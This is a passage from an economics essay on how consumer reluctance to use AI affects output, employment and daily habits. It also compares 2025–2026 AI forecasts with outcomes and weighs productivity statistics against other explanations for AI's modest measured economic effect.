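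Refusal also reduces output less when other obstacles already limit AI. Suppose AI cannot yet do 40% of the work for technical or legal reasons. Without any refusal, output would rise to 2.2 times its original level. If customers refused AI for another 15% of the work, it would rise to only 1.7 times, about a quarter less. With no other obstacles, the same refusal would cut output from 10 times its original level to 4.3 times, a loss of more than half. If people mostly refuse AI for jobs it cannot yet do, such as caring for a child, their refusal has little effect on output until AI can do those jobs.

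### Output, jobs and daily habits

Output can grow enormously even if consumers stubbornly refuse to adopt AI. If it grew 4.3-fold within twenty years, forecasters who expected a tenfold gain would be badly wrong about the size, but people living through the change would hardly call it slow. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 73 years to grow that much.

With fixed proportions, the share of workers in human-only jobs rises from 15% to 64%, so about half of the workforce has to change occupation. Consumers' refusal of AI therefore protects the number of jobs more than any particular worker's job. A bookkeeper might find work as a waiter or a carer, perhaps after long retraining. If σ is 2, people buy so many cheap AI-made goods that only 2% of workers remain in human-only jobs, even though customers still refuse AI for all of those jobs.

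If workers cannot move at all, the result is much worse. Nobody can produce more of the human part, so with fixed proportions output does not grow, and AI leaves more than three-quarters of workers with nothing to do. This is close to *GATE*'s option in which displaced workers leave the labour force. Consumer reluctance is only part of the cause, since retraining would remove most of the damage even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

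Daily habits can change much more or much less than output. A family might keep its human doctor, teacher and hairdresser and refuse to have a robot in the house, while buying food, clothes and insurance from firms that AI has transformed. Its routine would look familiar even though its income would buy several times as much. Conversely, someone who spends every evening talking to a free chatbot has changed how they live without adding much to measured output. The American research organisation RAND points out that gross domestic product (GDP) largely misses the value to consumers of free services such as chatbots.

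### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters have so far been most wrong about capability. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored the previous 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

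| | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
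| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Forecast errors are smaller lower down the table, where the results depend more on people and organisations. AI assistance with work tasks exceeded the forecast by less than two percentage points, and most forecasters were right about the economy as a whole. This roughly matches what Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts.

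Revenue is the hardest result to reconcile with widespread refusal. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month, so customers were evidently willing to pay more than the scenario had assumed. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high.

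At their July rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn $100 billion a year. That is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. AI companies could double their sales without visibly changing national economic figures.

### Productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together, these figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. When growth varies this much within a year, a single quarter is poor evidence for or against an AI boom.

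Furman sees signs that AI is raising productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". He estimates separately that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. This heavy spending adds so little because most of the equipment is imported. Neither figure measures what people gain from using AI. Construction adds to GDP even if nobody uses the finished data centre.

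Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predate generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. When demand is strong, companies work their existing equipment and staff harder, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

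### Explanations besides reluctance

Light use is enough to explain much of the weak effect. At the end of 2025, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks. If those tasks take up the same share of working hours and AI cuts the time they need by a quarter, it would save about 1.4% of all working hours. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is easy to miss among the swings in the official figures. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms either did not use AI or did not use it intensively.

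Reluctance could be one reason for the light use, but so could the slow reorganisation of firms, unreliable products and a lack of training. AI achieved some of its most impressive results only in the autumn of 2026, and companies cannot have rebuilt their operations around them in a few weeks. AI may also be less useful than its high benchmark scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks that are easiest to score are seldom the most important parts of a job.

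Some gains may never show up in the statistics. A worker who uses AI to finish a report an hour early and spends the hour on something else has gained, but the employer's output per paid hour stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to absorb some of the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many arguments, the lawyers become more productive but their clients are no better off.

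Comparing industries would help separate these explanations. If customers' reluctance is the main obstacle, productivity should grow faster in work where customers never see the AI, such as bookkeeping and warehouse planning, than in work where they deal with it directly, such as phone banking. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, productivity should grow faster at new firms than at old ones in both kinds of work. The national figures average across all these firms and industries, so they cannot show which obstacle is the main one.
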